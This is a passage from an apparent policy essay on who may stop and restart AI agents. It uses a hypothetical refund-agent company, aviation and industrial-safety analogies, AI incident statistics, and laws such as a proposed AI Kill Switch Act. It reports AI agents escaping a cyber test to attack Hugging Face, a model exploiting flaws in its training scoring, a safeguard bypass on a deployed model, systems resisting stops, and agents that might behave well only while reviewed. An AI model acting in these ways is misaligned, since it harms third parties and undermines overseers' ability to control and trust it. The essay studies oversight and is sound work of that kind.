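The principle depends partly on cost, since staff can usually undo a needless restriction more easily than a wrong payment. Suppose each extra hour of read-only access costs the company $2,000. If the agents return with the fault still present, the company loses $150,000 in the five minutes the operator takes to stop them. Restoring them an hour early is then worthwhile only if the chance that the fault remains is below 2,000/(2,000 + 150,000), or about 1.3%. The operator, who needed only a 1.7% suspicion to impose supervised mode, therefore needs to be almost 99% sure that the fault has gone before lifting the restriction.

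Pressure to resume also matters in deciding who may restart a system. Just after a stop, the harm has ended, the queue is growing by 580 customers a minute, and staff know very little about what went wrong, so resuming can look like the responsible choice. In July 2026 OpenAI restarted its cyber tests a day after rebuilding the repository its agents had broken into, and the agents soon escaped again. Nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused the quick restart, but waiting longer would have left more time to test the rebuilt repository.

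The need for speed justified letting a monitor act alone, but it is rarely a reason to let a monitor restore the agents. A stopped refund agent, for example, does no further damage while two managers discuss whether to restart it.

### Where the principle fails

When people's safety depends on the agents, stopping them can be more dangerous than letting them run. If agents check a hospital's medication orders for dangerous combinations, stopping them could harm a patient within minutes. At Lac-Mégantic, switching off the locomotive was the restrictive step, but it helped to release the train. For such services, the move that creates more danger should need more authority, whether it adds permissions or removes them. The hospital might let the nurse in charge restore the agents' access to allergy lists at once, but require evidence before restoring their power to change orders. It could also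 train staff to check orders by hand, which would make stopping the agents much safer.

Long restrictions can do lasting damage even when no lives depend on the service. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. According to Perez, a court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced it with another order that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An operator should therefore be able to stop a service for hours, but keeping it closed for weeks should require approval from someone senior and evidence about that specific service.

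### Reset and bypass rules in industry

When a safety instrumented system closes a feed valve, the pressure falls because the feed has stopped. If the valve reopened as soon as the pressure returned to normal, the pressure might climb back to the trip point. Plants therefore commonly require a person to reset the system after a trip, and that person should first find out why it tripped.

A bypass removes a protection while the process keeps running. According to Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, IEC 61511 requires a time limit, limits on how the plant may run in the meantime, and other protective measures. While a technician tests a pressure sensor, an operator might watch a second gauge and stand ready to press the manual stop. Operators must also know what to do before they remove the bypass. The site also calls for a management system that ensures somebody removes the bypass once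 it is no longer needed.

BFPA's *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024) reproduces an oil and gas industry rule that requires workers to get authorisation before they override safety equipment, deviate from procedures or cross a barrier. The rule treats both procedures and equipment as safety controls, so for the refund agents, a bypass would include raising the alarm limit, exempting some customers from checks, or telling reviewers to approve payments without reading them.

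Suppose the company expects a holiday sale to push genuine refunds to $50,000 a minute, above the $45,000 alarm. The sales director could request a higher limit, but the finance director would have to approve it. A written permit might raise the limit to $65,000 until midnight and require staff to check 20 random refunds a minute until then. At midnight the old limit would return automatically. If refunds were still high, the worst result would be a false trip costing $500.

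### A faulty sensor back in service

The 2018 Lion Air crash shows what can happen when equipment returns to service without an effective check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) reviewed the accident and quoted Indonesia's official investigation. An earlier repair had left a replacement angle sensor miscalibrated, and the repair shop missed the error. The standard installation test would have revealed it, but the investigators could not establish that anyone had tested the sensor properly after fitting it to the aircraft.

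The alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional indicator. The Indonesian investigators found that the alert was therefore missing on the flight before the crash, when one sensor was already giving false readings, and could not help mechanics find the fault. The aircraft crashed the next morning, killing all 189 people on board.

Nobody had deliberately bypassed these protections, and the crash had other causes, including the design of the flight-control software. But that software could act on one sensor, so whoever released the aircraft was also allowing a faulty sensor to trigger nose-down commands. The sensor's repair manual now requires a final independent check.

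### Grounding the 737 MAX

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA gave pilots a revised emergency procedure and let the model keep flying. A second 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the next day and the European regulator did so on 12 March, according to Perez. The FAA followed on 13 March.

Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, signed the American order under a law that lets the agency act immediately in an emergency. The order, published as the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), was based on wreckage showing the aircraft's configuration after take-off and on refined satellite data about its path. This evidence suggested similarities between the crashes and the "possibility of a shared cause". Aircraft already in the air could make their next planned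 landing but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, testing or repairs. The order would last until the FAA lifted it.

A government review later found that the FAA had held off to obtain and interpret more detailed data, and had not overridden internal recommendations, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. No MAX crashed during the delay, but two similar crashes in five months were strong grounds for suspicion, and the other regulators were right to ground the aircraft before they had proof.

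### Returning it to service

The FAA identified seven problems to solve. Five were the missing alert, the miscalibrated sensor and three faults in the flight-control software. The other two were the crews' difficulty in recognising and managing the failure, and a separate, rare computer fault that required a fast response from the pilots. Some of the fixes therefore went beyond the cause of the crashes.

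Boeing designed the changes, but the FAA kept every related approval for itself. It had good reason to, because an international review panel found signs of "undue pressures" from Boeing on employees who held FAA authority to approve design changes (Insurance Journal, 2019). An advisory board that included experts from NASA and the US Air Force reviewed the redesign, and none of its members had worked on the original certification. Regulators and airline pilots from several countries evaluated the new procedures and training.

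The separation was incomplete because the FAA controlled the decision but depended heavily on evidence from Boeing, the company that wanted to resume. The FAA carried out about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's.

The FAA lifted the 737 MAX grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but existing aircraft could not return to passenger service immediately. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), American operators had to complete a list of work on each one "before further flight", and pilots needed new training. FAA staff also inspected each newly built aircraft in person, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

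| Work required on each existing aircraft | Equivalent for the refund agents |
|---|---|
| Install new flight-control software and confirm the version on both computers | Install the corrected program and confirm the version on every server |
| Install display software that warns when the angle sensors disagree | Add an alarm for when reported refunds and the bank balance disagree |
| Put the new procedures in the flight manual | Rewrite the operators' instructions |
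| Separate certain wires | Move the monitor out of any account it shares with the agents |
| Test both angle sensors | Give the monitor refunds known to be wrong and check that it reacts |
| Make a readiness flight before any other flight, then fix any mechanical fault it reveals | Run the agents on test orders without real money, then fix any fault that appears |

Checking the version on every server would have caught Knight Capital's mistake, since its technician had updated only seven of the eight. EASA's *PAD 20-184* (2020), a proposal from the European regulator, would also have banned anyone from reinstalling the old software. The refund company needs a similar rule, because programs that recover automatically from a crash may load an earlier version and bring back the fault.

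Perez points out that the aircraft could return to service before the accident investigations were finished. Ethiopia's was still open when the FAA lifted the order. The FAA needed evidence that it had removed the danger, which can be available long before a full account of the accident.

### What the agents should have to show

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a system resume only after people have resolved the condition that stopped it and renewed its authority. For the refund agents, renewed authority would mean new payment credentials, perhaps with a lower spending limit, issued after somebody approved the evidence. Reactivating the old credentials would restore every permission the agents held before the fault. Perez finds that laws on stopping AI largely neglect restarting it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, however, returned in stages in the summer of 2026, after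 the company trained a filter to block the known way around its safeguards.

The company should first identify the cause and replay the complaints that led to wrong refunds, with payments switched off. If the corrected agents still approve the refunds, the fix has failed. Otherwise, staff should try variations of the complaints, because a fix may block one forged phrase but miss another with the same meaning.

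A trial on new complaints can then set an upper bound on how common any remaining fault is. If a share e of refunds is wrong and errors occur at random, the chance of n correct refunds in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. Even if reviewers recognise every mistake, the plan's test of 50 correct refunds therefore can't confidently rule out an error rate of 6%, which would cost $1,800 a minute at full speed. A run of 300 rules out rates above about 1%, and 3,000 rules out rates above about 0.1%.

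Twenty reviewers can check 300 refunds in 15 minutes, but 3,000 would take them two and a half hours, and another 87,000 customers would join the queue in that time. Staged restoration eases this trade-off. The company could start with ten agents, which make 20 refunds a minute, and have reviewers check each refund before payment. After 300 correct refunds, it could let 100 agents pay customers directly while staff check a random sample. If every refund then went wrong, the company would lose $10,000 a minute instead of $30,000. It would restore all 300 agents only after a longer period without errors.

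Sometimes engineers never find the cause, because a model's errors can be hard to explain or reproduce. The company could then leave the affected permission switched off. If it wants to restore the permission, an executive should accept the risk in writing and set a spending limit to cap the loss.

### The queue and the logs

Restarting the agents also restarts any work they left unfinished. If the agents had read-only access for four hours, staff could issue 4,800 refunds by hand in that time. If the complaints behind those refunds were still in the agents' queue, the agents might pay them all again, at a cost of $240,000.

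Staff should therefore sort the queue before the restart. They can cancel tasks that the agents had scheduled but not sent, and let the corrected agents assess those complaints again. For payments already sent, they need to ask the payment service whether each one went through, because a missing confirmation doesn't prove that a payment failed. Each refund should also have a unique number, so that the service can reject a second payment with the same number. Staff should also check messages between agents and notes in the agents' memory, since a bad instruction could survive there.

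Restarting can overwrite temporary files and the agents' memory, so staff should save the evidence first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends stabilising the situation after an incident, then preserving the evidence, finding the causes, correcting them and validating the correction. It also recommends logs that record the software and model versions, what the system observed, the actions it proposed and took, who authorised them, and when. The refund company should copy the logs to storage that neither the agents nor the operator can alter. Complaints contain personal information, so the company needs to limit who can read the copies and how long it keeps them.

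### Who certifies the restart

The stopped agents can help by explaining a decision or finding affected orders, but their assurance is weak evidence that the fault is gone. They may repeat the mistaken reasoning that caused the fault, or behave well only because they are under review.

Readings from the monitor that triggered a shutdown are not enough to justify a restart. Once an agent that issues refunds is shut down, refunds fall to zero, so the monitor will show normal readings even if the fault remains. If the original alarm was false, the monitor may need repair. Its test results are useful, but somebody should compare them with independent records, such as the bank's.

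The engineer who fixed the fault should present the evidence for a restart, and someone who did not make the fix and has no sales target should approve it. In a small company, this person might be the finance manager. Overruling a trip also restores the agents, so an executive who wants to do so should need the same evidence, unless the restriction itself is endangering people.

### When a timer may restore the agents

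A function in the original 737 MAX software switched itself back on while a false sensor reading persisted, showing the danger of automatic restoration. Under the new design, if the two sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the function switches off for the rest of the flight, and mechanics must restore it before the next one. The FAA accepted this design because the aircraft can fly and land safely without the function.

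Suppose a timer returned the refund agents to normal after every 15 minutes of supervised mode, whatever had triggered that mode. If every refund were wrong and the monitor took a minute to trip again, the company would lose $30,000 in that minute, and careless reviewers could release another $15,000 in wrong refunds before the next restart. The cycle would cost the company almost $170,000 an hour.

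Automatic restoration is reasonable when the cause is known, harmless and over. If supervised mode began only because the monitor lost its network connection for three minutes, the program could lift it once the connection returned and the monitor passed a test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises limiting repeated automatic recovery attempts. The company might allow two per shift and leave the third to the operator. A timer should never lift read-only access or shutdown mode at this company, because those modes usually follow evidence of a real fault.

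A service that people's lives depend on may need a different rule. If agents that answer emergency calls stopped and no operator responded within a minute, automatically restoring an older, tested version could be safer than leaving callers without an answer. The older version should only take calls and pass them to human dispatchers until someone finds the fault.

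## Who holds the authority in AI companies and in law today

Most AI systems that cause harm keep running until the harm is done. When one is stopped, it is usually by a company, an agency or a court, and seldom by an automatic cut-off. Perez drew these conclusions from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms and near misses that a non-profit has kept since 2020. The companies that build the most capable models, and the lawmakers who regulate them, have assigned only some of the power to intervene.

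### Who stopped harmful systems

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, and Perez used 80 of them to develop the classification rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

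In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. A later apology, software fix or lawsuit did not count as an interruption. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the harm was already over, so the incident counts as uninterrupted.

In the other 241 incidents, something did stop the system.

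| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages, and Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The categories do not separate operators' decisions from executives' decisions, but companies normally leave decisions this large to senior managers.

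The table probably understates how much harm automatic cut-offs prevent. If a monitor stops an agent before it does any damage, there may be nothing to report, whereas a product withdrawal makes the news. The figures therefore can't show that executives stop more harm than monitors do, but they suggest that once a harm is public, a person with institutional authority usually has to end it.

### Missing authority, missing technology and unused switches

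The models classified no incident as impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In another 506, a stop was technically available, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to build the technology first.

Perez cites COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, as an example of missing authority. Researchers and litigants documented its errors and racial skew for years. The courts that heard challenges let its use continue, and no other institution had a process for withdrawing it.

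The pattern is different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with limited supervision. The definition includes self-driving cars. The next table combines Perez's counts with the stop rate for each kind of system.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
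|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system lacked something, it lacked the technology. Perez emphasises this result, which supports building a cut-off before arguing about who should hold it. But the table also shows 47 agentic incidents in which a stop was available and nobody used it. This was the most common failure, and the same failure left the escalator at Davis station running for more than twenty minutes.

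Neither figure provides much information about software agents. Of the 30 agentic systems without the necessary technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Perez found only two systems in the whole collection that resisted a stop: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and Grok, a chatbot that kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

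### How reliable the classification is

Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Since most incidents involved no stop, two coders who often answered "no stop" without reading anything would often match. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed rate of agreement and E is the rate expected by chance, then

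kappa = (A − E)/(1 − E).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For what stopped the system, A is 0.80 and E is about 0.63, so kappa is 0.46. Kappa is 0.47 for whether AI was central and only 0.32 for feasibility. Perez points out that kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer dominates, but the feasibility results are still much less secure than the finding that most systems kept running.

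Perez settled most disagreements by rules set in advance, but personally decided those involving agentic systems or physical harm. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five, which suggests that two models can make the same mistake, as two monitors can.

The division between missing authority and missing technology is the weakest part of Perez's analysis. Perez has no agreement rate for it, and it depends heavily on a rule that required the models to count deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that platforms can't reliably detect such content would classify many of these cases as missing technology. The database also contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later, so its mix of cases may not resemble AI harm in general.

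### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework for managing the risks of their most capable models. According to Perez, all three concern decisions to develop or release a model, and none provides for halting one that is already running.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) considers three scenarios about the company's competitors, and in two of them Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (last revised in April 2026), the company withholds a model from release if the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) commits the company to "halt further development" at Critical, its highest level of dangerous capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework relies on containment, such as restricted permissions,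 to control a misaligned model.

These thresholds apply to whole models, and each company judges whether its own model has reached them. That judgement may also depend partly on AI. Anthropic warns in its policy that advanced systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to deceive people or obscure evidence. It says such analysis should meet very high standards of evidence, but Perez considers this a poor defence against a system that can hide the evidence.

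A European code of practice for general-purpose models also covers models that customers are already using. Companies that sign it promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks to society are unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, and the company again decides which risks are acceptable.

Perez's finding concerns what these frameworks contain, but companies also halt running activity without them. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI adopted a rule of pausing suspicious activity by default. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had undone some of the training of a model called Mythos Preview in February, after discovering that the model was exploiting flaws in how the training scored it. The company had also frozen some of its training environments in April. It announced neither step at the time. So companies can stop running activity, but outsiders often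 can't tell who may do so or when, and a company can change an internal rule more easily than a public commitment.

### OpenAI restricts its own model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack capability. It continued developing the model, but paused all internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools.

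OpenAI made this decision as a company. Perez mentions no government order and does not identify who gave the instruction, so this account does not show whether an executive, a committee or the security staff held the authority.

The restriction resembles fallback mode because people could keep working with Astra, but the model had less access. It was milder than the halt in OpenAI's framework. The company had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and that wording allowed it to continue. Restricting Astra may have been a good choice, since staff could learn more by testing it in isolation than by switching it off. But OpenAI had written the threshold, tested the model, interpreted the results and chosen the response, and it stood to gain from finishing Astra.

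### The US government restricts Anthropic's models

Two months earlier, a government had intervened. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department cited national security and told the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

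| Decision | Who made it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bar foreign nationals from both models | Commerce Department | 12 June |
| Withdraw both models from all users | Anthropic, in order to comply | After the letter |
| Let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5 | US government | 26 June |
| Lift the restrictions on both models | Commerce Department | 30 June |
| Offer Fable 5 worldwide again, with a new filter | Anthropic | 1 July |

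The later dates come from Perez and from HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), which adds that Anthropic cooperated and did not challenge the restrictions in court. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) identifies Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the official behind the order. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the order.

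The government therefore had the power to trigger the stop, although it had asked for a narrower one. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, most Americans could have kept their access. An organisation that can't stop only part of its service may have to stop all of it to comply with an order.

The government and Anthropic shared the authority to restore access. The government had to lift its restrictions before anyone abroad could use the models, and Anthropic decided what to change before it offered Fable again. The company trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Both sides could therefore point to a specific change, although Anthropic had no published standard for what would be enough.

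To justify the order publicly, the officials pointed to the bypass but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Outsiders could not check most of this. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or been disproportionate, but rejects the idea that Washington meant it as a kill switch against its allies.

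CEPA, a Washington research organisation that works on transatlantic policy, argues that the order hurt people who use such models to defend against cyberattacks, and angered Europeans. A company whose agents ran only on Fable 5 would have lost them that Friday, even though none of its own monitors, operators or executives had decided to stop them. The refund company's plan should therefore include a trigger for the loss of its model, which switches the work to either a second provider or a rota of staff who can issue refunds by hand.

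The same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT 5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Its executives formally still had the authority to decide, because the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements.

### What standards bodies and Microsoft advise

Most organisations that run agents do not build the models and have no framework of this kind. General standards give them some help. NIST's voluntary risk management framework calls for mechanisms to override or deactivate an AI system to be "in place and applied". Guidance attached to ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, recommends a plan for returning to an earlier version and support for turning features off.

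Microsoft's 2022 standard for its own developers is more detailed. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand "when and how to override, intervene, or interrupt the system". Developers must also describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every place where the system runs. The timing information is especially useful because an operator who revokes a permission needs to know whether it will take effect in two seconds or twenty minutes.

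Perez notes that the documentation required by Microsoft's standard presupposes a way to stop the system but does not oblige developers to build one. These documents also mostly let each organisation choose who will use the controls. That is reasonable for standards meant to suit both hospitals and retailers, but it means a company can follow the advice on rollback plans and still have nobody on the night shift with permission to carry one out.

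### What existing laws require

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The others mostly let authorities suspend a service or restrict its use.

The EU's AI Act divides the power among private parties. Article 14(4)(e) requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to build them so that human overseers can interrupt them. Article 26(5) requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them. If an organisation has reason to think a system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. In the terms used for the refund company, article 14 gives operators a trigger and article 26 requires their employer to use it.

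Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so agents that only issue refunds would probably fall outside it.

No public authority can press the stop button that article 14 requires. National regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

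An organisation with a duty under article 26 to stop using an AI system may struggle to tell when that duty applies. It must monitor the system against the provider's instructions, and it usually can't inspect the model. It may also lack the means to stop the system, because it may not control the servers where the model runs.

South Korea gives the power to more people. The head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the law does not specify which agency should act or which company should carry out the order. Vietnam's law is clearer. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who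 can also order a suspension themselves.

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives whoever receives these reports the power to interrupt the model.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create such a power. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July with one co-sponsor, Representative Moran, and the House sent it to a subcommittee. It had not become law when Perez reviewed it in October.

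The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

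Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that one of four things has happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
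- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The second trigger would come far too late for most companies. At $30,000 a minute, the refund agents would need more than two days to lose $100 million. The fourth trigger could be very broad, since an agent that orders live fish for an office vending machine is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Preventing excessive orders would then depend mostly on the proportionality requirement.

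The bill excludes all four if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which leaves a gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test when they escaped. A court might decide that the test ended once they reached someone else's servers, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it hadn't. The bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

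A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company at the revenue threshold could lose a year's AI income in 25 days. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

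The bill clearly assigns the authority to issue an order but includes almost nothing about restoration. It sets no expiry date for an order and no test that a company must pass to resume. Anthropic's models were back within three weeks in June, but a company under this bill could wait much longer without knowing what evidence would suffice.

### California and Britain

California nearly enacted a shutdown law in 2024. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every modified version under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

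*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that revived part of the idea. State officials had two months to consult experts and recommend changes to the law, including a kill switch that an independent organisation would check regularly (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The order itself did not give anyone the power to shut down a model.

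The recommendations followed on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and use, and externally verified shutdown plans. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Legislators would still have to turn this into law, and the scope of the shutdown power would depend on their wording. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a power over systems that state officials "deem dangerous", which would be much wider than a power limited to systems that have already caused a defined kind of harm.

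The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The headline's quotation, which continues "created in the US", points to a difficulty for any country whose companies and hospitals use foreign models. Britain could order firms to cut off access within its borders, but it could not easily make an American company stop a model on American servers. This is a good argument against expecting a British switch to control AI worldwide, but a weaker one against a switch for agents that run in British hospitals, where local organisations control the accounts and permissions.

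### Should a government hold the switch?

Companies have a conflict of interest when they decide whether to stop their own products. OpenAI's staff saw an alert about the cyber test on 27 June and let the test continue. Nobody has shown that money influenced that decision, but the company that later suffered the attack had no say in it. A government can act for people outside the company, and the law can require it to explain itself to the public.

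It can also compel several companies to act together, which may be necessary because different companies control the places where an agent system can be stopped. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers all had to help contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading across the internet in 2008. They cooperated voluntarily, and one participant later said, in a review that Perez quotes, that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

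Anthropic objected to the June order but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The June order also illustrates the main objection. Rozenshtein, writing in the legal publication *Lawfare*, considered the order's legal basis plausible but the facts murky. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes Rozenshtein as arguing that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it. A later *Lawfare* article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), similarly objects that the newer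 proposals leave it unclear who would act, what they would shut off and what would justify it.

This objection is strongest when officials have no law written for the purpose, because they will then use whatever law they have. An export rule is a poor fit because it governs who uses a model rather than what the model is doing. A statute with defined triggers, time limits and appeals would answer much of the objection, though the AI Kill Switch Act lacks the time limits.

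A government switch would also attract attackers. The title of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is extreme, but the worry is reasonable, since anyone who could forge a shutdown order might disable services that hospitals or power companies depend on. An order that only asks a company's staff to act is slower than a control that officials can operate remotely, but it is harder to exploit because the staff can call back to check.

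*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), focuses on what an order would have to specify. It explains that people can intervene at several levels, from the hardware and buildings to the networks and software through which agents act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" with technical control, who may not be the model's developer. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

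The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider may only need to close an account. If an agent has escaped without its owner's knowledge, several firms may have to take broader and more disruptive steps. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want officials to establish where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked.

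In the Hugging Face attack, officials would have been stuck on the first of these. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI took another four days to trace them to its own test. Until then, a minister with full legal authority would not have known whom to order to act. Better incident reporting might have shortened that time, but a stronger shutdown power alone would not have.

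Even when officials know where a system is, they may be unable to stop it quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Many data centres also have backup power, which kept some running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

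Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The same criticism applies inside a company. The refund company can name a director, a deputy and an operator for every mode in its plan, but none of them holds real authority until someone has revoked the payment credentials in a drill and confirmed that payments stop.

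## Ways of dividing the authority, tested on hard cases

Once the refund company has a working cut-off, it must decide who may use it. Most proposals for AI agents resemble one of four divisions. In an automatic division, monitors may impose any degraded mode and people may only lift it. In an advisory division, monitors only warn and a person decides. In a graded division, monitors impose minimally disruptive, reversible modes, operators order shutdowns and executives decide on long closures. In a plural division, several independent organisations can each stop their own part of the system.

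### The automatic division

The argument for this division is that people often stop machines too late or not at all, while a needless restriction lasts only until somebody lifts it. This argument assumes that restricting the agents is always safe, that the monitor can recognise a fault, and that people won't lift restrictions carelessly.

*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) comes close to this position. It proposes that agents turn tasks they repeat into fixed routines. If a check fails, the system withdraws the routine and returns the task to a less autonomous level without asking anybody, but a person must authorise each increase in autonomy. The work continues after a withdrawal, so the proposal supports automatic narrowing more than automatic closure. The paper also describes the shift of people from catching errors to authorising changes as a "bet", because operators may become complacent.

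*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that diagnoses the electrical systems of autonomous service vehicles. If data are missing or the evidence conflicts, a supervising program blocks any action, gives a short explanation and calls a person. This makes sense as long as the vehicle is safe without the agent's help.

### The advisory division

When faults are rare, most alarms are false, and a stop can hurt customers whom the monitors don't track. An advisory division therefore leaves the decision to a person who can weigh both risks and be held accountable for the result. This works only if that person is available, has time to think and is willing to act.

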